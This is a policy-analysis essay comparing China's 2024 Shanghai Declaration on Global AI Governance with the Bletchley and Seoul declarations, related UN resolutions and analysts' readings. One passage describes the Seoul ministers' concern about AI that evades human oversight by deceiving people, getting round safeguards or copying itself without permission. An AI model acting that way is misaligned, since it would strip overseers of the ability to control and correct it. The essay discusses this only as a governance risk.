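# The 2024 Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance Compared with the Bletchley and Seoul Declarations

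## How the three declarations were made and who endorsed them

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is a statement of principles that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced on 4 July 2024 at the city's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). Commentators usually compare it with two earlier declarations. The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Seoul Declaration came out of the follow-up summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024.

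They read Bletchley and Seoul as being about the dangers of the most powerful models, and Shanghai as being about getting poorer countries a share of the technology. Chinese state media somewhat encouraged this reading. Two days after the announcement, the state news agency Xinhua (2024) stressed the use of AI "to bolster the capabilities of developing nations", though the same report opened with China's call for AI to be safe and controllable.

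The Bletchley Declaration uses "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time, and for some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In the development agenda, "capacity-building" means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions they need to develop, use and govern AI. It is mainly intended to benefit the Global South, a political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.

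China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so it is hard to divide the endorsers of the three declarations into a Western camp and a Chinese one.

| Date | Text | Who issued it | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | A national statement, with no co-signatories |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the summit | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States |
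| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and its annex | National leaders | Ten countries and the EU |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | AI companies | 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| 4 July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | Announced by Chen Jining at WAIC | Nobody named |

The three declarations are statements of political position, not treaties, so governments that endorsed them accepted no legal duty. The texts use the language of intention ("we resolve", "we affirm", "we agree to promote"), set no penalties, and assign no court or inspector to check what happened afterward.

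### Bletchley

The sequence began on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the British summit, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, China's gathering for the countries in its overseas infrastructure programme. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety social enterprise, described it as the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance. The Government of China has continued to use the initiative's text, which opens its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to a UN commission on science and technology.

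China had therefore already published its position when its delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, arrived at Bletchley. At the opening plenary, he cited the Initiative and called for stronger management of AI's risks, human control of AI, and more representation and a larger voice for developing countries in governing it. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed to the declaration that same day, 1 November.

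The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of the "countries represented" and has no signature page, although people commonly say that countries "signed" it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said afterwards that China had "ended up signing the same communique that everyone else did". The list includes Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda as well as the United States, its allies and China, so a good part of the Global South endorsed a text about frontier risk before the Shanghai Declaration existed. New Zealand joined almost a year later, on 23 October 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the Bletchley Declaration as the first major international declaration on AI safety to carry the names of both the United States and China.

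The second day was less inclusive. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a session on testing advanced models, attended by AI companies and the leaders or representatives of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU. China's science ministry said that Wu also attended a ministerial meeting that day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants, that Wu was not in the group photograph, and that Britain declined to say why China did not join the senior meeting.

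### Seoul

The hosts of the second summit kept this arrangement, holding a leaders' session online on 21 May 2024 and a ministers' session in Seoul the next day. On the eve of the summit, Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that the leaders of the Group of Seven, Singapore and Australia had been invited to the first session and China had not, although Beijing had confirmed that an official would attend the second. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the organisers reused the Bletchley invitation list.

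The ten countries that issued the Seoul Declaration with the EU are the same ten that took part in the second-day testing session at Bletchley. China is not among them because it was not invited to take part, so its absence doesn't show what Beijing thought of the wording. Brazil, India, Kenya and the other developing countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are also missing from the Seoul Declaration.

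The leaders attached a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science to their declaration, which set out a shared ambition to build an international network. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit. By the end of the Seoul summit, CSIS noted, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own, and the EU had proposed that its AI Office do the same work.

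The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May and lists its endorsers, 27 countries and the EU. The ministers undertook, among other things, to identify thresholds of capability or danger above which an AI model would pose a severe risk unless its makers added safeguards. China was invited this time but did not join the statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese representatives attended in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety".

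Brazil, Ireland and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the latter. Few people would take Ireland's absence for a rejection of frontier safety, which is a reason to be careful in interpreting China's. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions, including China but not Brazil or Ireland. All of them except China adopted the statement. China's absence therefore looks more like a decision than an oversight, since it took part in the discussion.

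The reason for the decision is unknown, and no Chinese or Korean official seems to have given one in public. In its statement, the British government gave no reason and said it looked forward to "continued engagement with China". Yang (2024), in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, a report in the state-owned China Daily, lists the governments that backed the leaders' declaration but does not mention China's absence. Beijing may have disliked a particular passage, or may have been unwilling to endorse a statement that builds expressly on the previous day's talks, from which the hosts had excluded China. It may also have lacked time to clear the text at home. These are guesses, and nothing on record favours one over another.

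The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement, which contradicts the official lists. It also cites the South Korean president's office as saying that continued contact kept it possible for China's leaders to take part in later summits, but this does not explain what happened in May.

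### The companies' commitments

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, was among the 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. The others included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the French firm Mistral AI.

The promises were more specific than anything the governments had agreed. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, explaining how it measured the risks of its frontier models. In the framework, the company would state when a severe risk became intolerable and how it would keep risks below that threshold. If no safeguard was enough, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Zhipu's chief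 executive, Peng Zhang, said in support that developers had to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards.

The signatories did not all agree on how freely to release models. In their statements of support, Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates both advocated open source, meaning code or models that anyone may use and modify. A looser practice, called open-weight, requires developers to release only the model's trained parameters. Some Chinese and American developers agree on how freely models should be released.

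Zhipu's signature shows that a leading Chinese developer was willing to accept frontier-risk language in front of an international audience, and Yang reported it in China Daily with no sign of awkwardness. The signature does not commit the Chinese government or the rest of Chinese industry. Tencent took part in the ministers' sessions but was not among the first 16 signatories. The February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, called compliance patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promises.

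### Shanghai

The Shanghai Declaration is a different kind of document, and its authorship is unclear. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) says Chen Jining "officially released" it, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the conference issued it. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) says the event adopted it, which suggests that delegates agreed to it. Zhu's *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (2024), written for a Shanghai news site, describes it as "representing China's stance on artificial intelligence".

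The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) carries the name of the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, a municipal body, and has no list of signatories. It uses "we" throughout, including in a decision "to jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. Readers can look up who "we" are in the Bletchley Declaration, but they cannot tell whether the Shanghai text means the city, the Chinese state, the conference organisers or everyone at the conference.

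In practice, it makes sense to treat the declaration as the Chinese government's position rather than only the city's. Premier Li Qiang spoke at the ceremony where Chen announced it, and national bodies hosted the conference alongside the Shanghai government. *WAIC 2024* (2024), from the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, lists the foreign ministry, the science and technology ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator among the hosts.

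About 1,000 people attended the opening, among them the president of Brazil's Supreme Court, the head of UNIDO and Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president who runs the New Development Bank, but their attendance was not an endorsement of the declaration. The declaration itself treats support as still to come. It closes by looking forward to "positive responses from governments", scientists, industry and others, and Chen made the same appeal from the stage. Later that month, Huanqiu's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024), a Chinese news report, cited a Fudan University researcher as saying that the declaration had met with a positive response from all quarters, but the report names no government. No formal endorsement by a foreign government since then is easy to find, though one may exist.

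The British hosts gathered governments to agree on a text, whereas the organisers in Shanghai published one and invited replies. The endorsement totals, 28 countries for Bletchley and none for Shanghai, therefore do not show how popular each agenda was. A fairer test of support for China's development agenda is the UN resolution on AI capacity-building that China proposed. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus three days before the Shanghai announcement.

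Chinese officials acted as though they could support both texts. On 5 July, the day after Chen's announcement, Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened a forum on frontier AI safety at the same conference. Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum, reports that he cited both Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration.

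## What the texts say and leave out

Little in Xi's initiative contradicts the Bletchley Declaration, so Zhuang did not have to choose between them. The Shanghai Declaration likewise contradicts little in the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and differs from them mostly in what the drafters chose to spell out.

The two Seoul texts also differ from each other. The leaders' declaration, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), is short and general. It mentions frontier AI in a single sentence, about the companies that build it, and does not mention weapons or systems escaping human control. The ministers' statement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), addresses both.

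| Matter | Bletchley | Seoul | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic harm from frontier AI, especially through biotechnology and cybersecurity; also bias, privacy and disinformation | Leaders: a "broad range" of risks. Ministers: chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades oversight | Data security, privacy, hacking, disinformation, terrorism, organised crime, effects on jobs |
| Who must act | Frontier developers above all | Developers, governments and AI safety institutes | Governments, with self-discipline in industry |
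| Development and access | Capacity-building for developing countries | Leaders: narrower digital divides. Ministers: capacity-building and joint research | Fair distribution of infrastructure, technology transfer, training |
| Openness | Transparency about how developers handle risks | Shared test data and safety research | Shared research resources, no technical barriers |
| Rights and sovereignty | Human rights, with room for national differences | Human rights; the leaders add democratic values | Equal rights for countries, respect for local laws and social systems |
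| Forum | Existing bodies and further AI summits | The next summit, in France; the leaders also list the UN, G7, G20, OECD and others | The UN as "main channel" |

The Shanghai Declaration has 19 paragraphs in its five parts: seven on development, five on safety, three on governance, two on public participation and two on social well-being. The Seoul ministers' statement has 13 in its three main parts: six on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Safety therefore accounts for about a quarter of the paragraphs in the Shanghai Declaration and nearly half of those in the ministers' statement. The ministers' statement opens with safety, and the Shanghai Declaration opens with development.

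This is a real difference in emphasis, though innovation and inclusivity together still fill more than half of the ministers' main paragraphs. The headings are also a poor guide to their contents. One of Shanghai's seven "development" paragraphs is about obeying other countries' laws, and a paragraph on testing and certifying AI is in the governance part. A count gives a sentence about personal data the same weight as one about biological weapons and cannot show how seriously anyone meant either. The Bletchley Declaration has no headed parts, so its proportions would depend on who sorted the text.

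### Risks and responsibilities

At Bletchley, governments accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They warned that people might misuse a model on purpose, or that a model might fail to follow human intent. They said these dangers were hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

The Seoul ministers made this worry more specific by describing two kinds of model that a laboratory could, at least in principle, test for. One gives non-state groups meaningful help in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. The other evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. This second danger is usually called loss of control.

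Neither description has a counterpart in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text, which contains no reference to frontier models, weapons or catastrophe. Its safety part opens with data security and privacy. It then turns to hacking and malware, the manipulation of public opinion, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. Nearly all of these are things that people do with AI or to data. (The Chinese word behind "safety", *anquan*, can also mean "security".)

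China had endorsed the word "catastrophic" eight months earlier in the Bletchley Declaration, so leaving it out of the Shanghai text does not amount to rejecting it. The Bletchley Declaration also covers everyday harms. It lists bias, privacy, data protection and deceptive content, and calls them all critically important before turning to frontier AI.

The Shanghai Declaration also calls for preventive measures. It encourages each country to set up ethical review of research and a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and it calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. The Bletchley Declaration similarly suggests that countries might classify risks according to national circumstances. But the Shanghai Declaration has no equivalent of the severe-risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul undertook to identify.

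The Shanghai Declaration calls for "human decision-making and supervision" in a sentence about using AI to prevent AI risks. The phrase most naturally means that people should supervise that work, which is narrower than summaries may suggest. The declaration extends the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which is firmer. In that earlier text, the Chinese government asked research and development bodies to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The initiative is therefore the better source to cite for Chinese concern about loss of control.

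The summit texts focus more on the companies that build the most powerful systems. The Bletchley Declaration gives these developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and encourages them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The Seoul ministers added that governments would promote credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries. They also hoped to finish proposals on thresholds before the French summit, one of the few deadlines in these documents.

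The ministers planned for AI safety institutes to share test data and collaborate on testing guidelines. The annex to the leaders' declaration, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), lists further steps governments might take, such as exchanging information about what models can do and monitoring safety incidents.

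The Shanghai Declaration spreads responsibility more evenly than the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. It calls for countries to write their own laws and for industry to adopt "self-discipline norms", but places no special duty on developers of the strongest models. It also promises public consultation and surveys so that ordinary people can take part in decisions about AI. The other two declarations call for work with civil society but make no promise that specific.

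### Development, openness and two missing phrases

The English text of the Shanghai Declaration contains neither "open source" nor "capacity-building", though it is often summarized as calling for open-source AI and for capacity-building in the Global South. The word "capacity" occurs once, in the safety part, in a phrase about technology for governing AI. The declaration also mentions developing countries by name only once, in a call to increase their representation and voice.

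The Bletchley Declaration mentions developing countries as often as the Shanghai Declaration does, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement mentions them twice. Both also refer to capacity-building, a phrase that people associate with China's agenda but that doesn't appear in the Shanghai Declaration. The Bletchley Declaration welcomes policies that could help developing countries with capacity-building, and the Seoul statement commits its signatories to it as part of AI education.

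The Shanghai Declaration makes arguably more ambitious commitments. It promises to "promote fair distribution of AI infrastructure", avoid technical barriers and set up platforms for transferring technology. Capacity-building can be limited to courses and advice, but infrastructure presumably includes data centres and chips, which cost far more. However, the declaration does not define "AI infrastructure" or explain what a fair distribution would be.

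The Chinese wording does not support the claim about open source either. The declaration's passage on openness, as reproduced in a Xinhua commentary carried by Huanqiu, uses *kaifang* (开放), the general term for openness, rather than *kaiyuan* (开源), which means open source. The passage concerns cooperation on research resources, which a government could support without wanting companies to publish their models.

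The commentary could also make the quoted passage seem harsher than it is. Just before quoting it, Xinhua attacked the policy of "small yard, high fence", an American phrase for strict controls on a few important technologies, and condemned technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions. The passage uses none of those expressions, and its nearest equivalent is a mild request to avoid technical barriers.

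The stronger language comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, the Chinese government called for making AI technologies publicly available "under open-source terms". The government also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

The Shanghai Declaration reuses the initiative's wording on equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, on testing by risk level, and on AI that people can trace. It leaves out the initiative's call for open source, its attacks on exclusive groups and coercion, and its plea for restraint in military AI. Nobody seems to have explained these cuts. One plausible reason is that an argument about American sanctions could weaken a text that invites foreign governments to respond. The declaration is milder than the initiative, and Chinese texts of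 2025 and 2026 returned to open source.

The term "open source" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration or in the Seoul leaders' or ministers' texts. The ministers came closest when they promised to make AI-related resources easier for small firms, universities and individuals to obtain, while protecting intellectual property.

### Rights, sovereignty and the choice of forum

The Shanghai Declaration does not contain the phrase "human rights". It refers to equal rights for countries, and offers individuals mainly protection of their personal information. The Bletchley Declaration and both Seoul texts mention human rights, but only the Seoul leaders' declaration, endorsed by ten countries and the EU, adds "democratic values". The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, which omit that phrase, were endorsed by wider groups that included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab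 Emirates.

The Chinese government's 2023 initiative is again blunter than the Shanghai Declaration about sovereignty. It uses the word "sovereignty" and objects to the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The Shanghai Declaration refers instead to each country's right to independent development. It asks those who supply AI abroad to follow local laws and respect local social systems, traditions and values.

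That request could have practical effects. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes 2023 Chinese rules that forbid generative AI from producing content inciting the subversion of state power. A foreign company offering a chatbot in China would have to obey such a rule, and a government could cite the Shanghai wording to defend censorship. Bletchley's references to national circumstances and legal frameworks give governments some of the same freedom, but that declaration also includes a commitment to human rights.

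The texts also differ on where governments should discuss AI. The Bletchley Declaration favours existing international bodies and future AI safety summits, and gives the UN no special place. The Seoul Declaration lists the UN alongside the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI. Of these, China belongs only to the UN and the G20. The Shanghai Declaration calls for a worldwide governance mechanism with the UN as the main channel. China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative went a little further and supported talks, within the UN framework, on an international institution to govern AI.

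### The two UN resolutions of 2024

In 2024, both governments took their ideas to the UN, where they needed other countries' agreement. The American text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), came first, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March. According to the journal note, it was the Assembly's first resolution on AI and created no rules or institutions.

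Its full title ends with the words "for sustainable development", which is largely its subject. Member states resolved to bridge digital divides and called for capacity building, technology transfer and funding for developing countries. They also called for help with "compute resources", the hardware and processing time that AI needs. They encouraged testing before deployment and asked governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. They wanted research into both the benefits and risks of open source. The text does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm or biological weapons.

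When American diplomats wrote for the whole UN membership, they produced a text about development and rights that focused much less on extreme dangers than the declaration their government had endorsed at Bletchley. This counts against the view that development is the Chinese agenda and frontier risk the Western one. The intended audience seems to explain much of the difference between these documents.

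China's UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July and is the correct source for the phrase that people attribute to Shanghai. In it, member states encouraged training, joint laboratories, technical assistance and more finance for developing countries. The resolution is much more cautious about open source than the initiative, noting the benefits of open software, models and data "as well as the potential risks". It also contains the human rights language that the Shanghai Declaration lacks, and provides for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms".

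The American draft began with 55 sponsors, including Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. China's began with 28, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Cuba and Iran, but none from the G7 or the EU. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia initially sponsored both.

The two resolutions' lists of sponsors then converged. The American resolution had 123 co-sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. China was one of them, and joined "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The UN General Assembly's record of the later sponsors of China's resolution includes the United States, Russia and most EU members, but not India. It includes all ten countries that had issued the Seoul Declaration six weeks earlier.

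Co-sponsoring a non-binding text commits a country to little, and Bloomberg called China's resolution largely symbolic. The American and Chinese resolutions both call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", but the two countries still disagreed over investment restrictions. ABC News reported that on the day the General Assembly adopted China's resolution, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked Washington for its positive role. He then criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips, which in China's view did not foster an inclusive business environment.

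Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. In the resolution, member states supported a central role for the UN in international development cooperation and an "important" one in AI capacity-building, but left open who should govern AI.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a small group through making a dangerous virus. Under the Bletchley Declaration, the company has a strong responsibility to test for such a capability and deal with it, and governments share an interest in understanding the risk. The declaration does not settle whether the company may release the model.

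The Seoul ministers described almost exactly this case. Evaluators would measure how much the model helps, compare the result with a threshold and judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The ministers had not yet set the threshold, and they named nobody with the power to stop a release. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closer, since signatory companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within their own limits.

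Under the Shanghai Declaration, governments would work together to stop terrorists from using the model, and a national system of risk-based testing might identify the danger beforehand. But nothing in the declaration would prompt testers to check whether the model can help with biology. Human supervision would also be of little use in this case, because the person using the model intends to do harm.

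The initiative expresses the same concern about terrorists and includes a similar system of risk levels, but it also calls for open-source release. These aims can conflict, because a company cannot take back a model's parameters once it has published them, and users may be able to remove the safeguards. The Chinese government did not explain which aim should take priority. The two UN resolutions contain only general warnings about malicious use, although the American one encourages testing before deployment and the Chinese one acknowledges that open models carry risks.

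### A poor country that wants AI in its hospitals

A health ministry may want AI to help read X-rays in a country with few specialists and hardly any computing power. The Bletchley Declaration lists health among the public services that AI could improve. It also welcomes support for capacity-building, which might get the country some training, but it does not mention computing power.

The Seoul leaders offered little beyond a wish to bridge digital divides. Their ministers mentioned healthcare, joint research and talent development with developing countries, but their promise of easier access to AI resources was mainly for small firms, universities and researchers. They also encouraged low-power chips and models that need fewer resources. Their reasons were environmental, but this might help a hospital with an unreliable electricity supply more than anything else in the statement.

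The Shanghai Declaration fits the ministry's problem better than the summit texts do. It names healthcare twice and calls for fair distribution of infrastructure, which is close to what the country lacks. Foreign suppliers would also have to respect the country's laws, including any on patient records. The initiative would add open-source models, which the hospitals could download for free but would still need machines to run.

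The American-led UN resolution is the most explicit on computing power, since it refers to compute resources. China's resolution refers more broadly to infrastructure, and covers finance and training more fully. Unlike the Shanghai text, both resolutions encourage developers to take account of many languages in training data, which would matter if the hospitals wanted a system that could talk to patients.

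The ministry could quote any of these documents in a request for help, but none of them names a donor, a sum of money or a delivery date. The most specific task in China's resolution is for the UN Secretary-General to produce a report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties that developing countries face.

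## How analysts explain the differences

Analysts have several explanations for why the Shanghai drafters passed over frontier models and gave so much space to infrastructure and technology transfer. Nobody can tell from the wording alone which is right, and analysts' preferences depend a good deal on what other Chinese documents they read alongside the declaration.

### Compatible, or merely vague

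In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, Cai (2024), of Fudan University in Shanghai, found China's stance "largely consistent" with other initiatives such as the Bletchley Declaration because they all promote international cooperation. This is weak evidence, since hardly any government would declare itself against cooperation. The wording of the Shanghai and Bletchley declarations would have been stronger evidence. She does not discuss the absence of severe-risk thresholds from the Shanghai text.

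Cai thinks China stands out for opposing ideological divisions and defending each country's development path and technological rights. The Shanghai Declaration clearly defends separate paths, but the language about ideology comes from Xi's 2023 initiative, in which the Chinese government opposed "drawing ideological lines". Cai treats the two documents as one framework, which is reasonable but makes the Shanghai text sound more combative than it is.

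She is more open about China's weaknesses than the Chinese government is in its official statements. She puts Chinese developers about ten months behind American ones in fundamental work on large language models, and says China has long lagged in building international mechanisms.

Huw Roberts, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, is less impressed by the declaration than Cai, who sees "concrete strategies" in it. In *China's ambitions for global AI governance* (2024), Roberts describes it as short and lacking in detail, and writes, "When read in isolation, it carries little significance." He thinks it matters only as part of a wider Chinese effort that began with Xi's initiative and included the UN resolution on capacity-building. He finds the same preference for the UN and attempt to champion the Global South in the declaration, the initiative and the resolution.

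Roberts also doubts that China was acting mainly from strength. Western governments had led most of the earlier work on AI principles, at bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the G7, and had sometimes meant to keep China out, though this fits the OECD and G7 better than UNESCO, to which China belongs. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chinese officials saw a threat to political stability, banned it, and made domestic companies seek approval before releasing chatbots to the public. Meanwhile, AI governance became a priority for world leaders, and China risked having even less say in it. On this account, Beijing's proposals were largely a reaction to foreign technology and a diplomatic calendar set by others.

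The dates fit this explanation. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a broader pattern that also fits, in which the balance between control and growth shifts with China's view of its own technological and economic position. If that is right, a Chinese text from July 2024 is a poor guide to what Beijing would write two years later.

Roberts's explanation of Seoul is less convincing. He suggests that China may have refused to join the ministers' statement because it was reluctant to engage with initiatives that neither it nor the UN leads. But China had endorsed the British-led Bletchley Declaration only six months earlier, and the hosts in Seoul had left China out of the leaders' session.

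### Influence abroad and access to chips

Other analysts start from what China stands to gain. In a 2024 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Benjamin Herscovitch argued that Beijing wanted to discredit American restrictions on advanced chips while presenting itself as a development partner for the Global South. His main evidence was the passage in Xi's initiative that opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". That passage very likely refers to the American restrictions.

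However, the Shanghai drafters dropped it, which would be odd if Beijing's main purpose in July 2024 had been to protest about chips. The rest of Herscovitch's argument holds up better, because a government that wanted poorer countries' support would probably offer them infrastructure and technology transfer. But so would a government that simply wanted to help them, and nobody can tell the two motives apart from the text.

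Later versions of this argument focus more on values than on chips. Basu (2026) contends in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that China wants the world's AI rules to mirror the Communist Party's authoritarian domestic norms. He says that China once relied on exporting infrastructure and now also tries to change the language of international forums. Wang (2026) objects in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that China's framework puts sovereignty and state control first and gives limited attention to anyone outside government.

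The Shanghai Declaration does not mention human rights, which supports Wang's argument. Her point about people outside government fits the declaration less well, because it promises public consultation. It is unclear whether Chinese officials would honour such a promise at home.

By 2026, some critics were calling China's efforts an "AI governance offensive", including Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026) quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks China promotes openness because it still needs foreign chips, talent and research. The article also tempers the alarm in its title by citing a treaty against weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, which attracted few supporters.

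Bilal Habib Qazi, writing in Asia Times in July 2026, accepts that Beijing's interests shape its offer but does not think this should deter developing countries. They have long had to follow AI rules that others wrote, so he thinks an invitation to help write some is worth accepting. He would judge China by what it delivers over the next five years. His argument seems the best reply to the strategic one, because a data centre can be useful even if the donor built it out of self-interest.

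Chinese commentators have the same suspicion about American talk of safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for developers to slow down and for tighter chip controls on China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cited Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Amodei's request for chip controls gave that view some support. But a proposal from either country can serve that country's interests and still be a sensible response to a real danger.

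### The trouble with *anquan*

When Chinese officials write about AI safety, it is often unclear which dangers they mean. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment traces much of the confusion to the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". An official who uses it may mean a model that escapes human control, a model that hackers can break into, or a chatbot that discusses forbidden political subjects. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where he cannot tell which meaning is intended.

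For years, senior Party leaders have spoken of making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Based on the context, Sheehan thinks they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not how a model might behave. The internet regulator's early rules on recommendation systems and deepfakes likewise required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations" of their algorithms, mostly to stop politically sensitive content and protect some economic and social rights.

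The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text has a very similar formula near the start, in a promise to develop AI while ensuring "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". This wording alone is not evidence of concern about frontier risk. It could just as well be the Party's usual phrase, though a reader familiar with the Bletchley Declaration might take it for a promise about dangerous models.

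Sheehan is similarly careful about China's endorsement of the non-binding Bletchley Declaration. Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would exclude them from international rule-making. Signing kept China involved, whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the text. If that was why China signed, people who cite Bletchley as proof that Beijing and Washington agreed about catastrophic risk are claiming too much.

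A government can want a say in AI governance and also worry about AI. Some evidence of Chinese worry predates the British summit, so Beijing did not get the idea from Bletchley. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about machines that might improve themselves until they far surpassed people, which warned that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao had unusual access to power, as the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. That September, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi's initiative used almost the same words two years later.

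According to Sheehan, scientists also have more influence over AI policy in China than in the United States, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders are less keen to join public debate. In October 2023, Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, and Lan Xue, who chaired the science ministry's committee, joined Western researchers in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction.

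At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that research should shift urgently towards safety. Gao, by contrast, described human-level AI as a distant prospect. When leading Chinese scientists discussed safety at the event, they talked about little besides frontier models, so ignorance of the subject cannot explain why the organisers left these models out of the declaration.

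### What the Party and its regulators wrote at home

Within weeks of the Shanghai conference, the Party's leaders mentioned AI safety in a much more important document, the decision of the Third Plenum. This meeting is held about once every five years to set economic and social policy. The official English version of the decision calls for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

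The sentence again uses the word *anquan*, but here its position in the document helps clarify the meaning. It appears in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not censorship.

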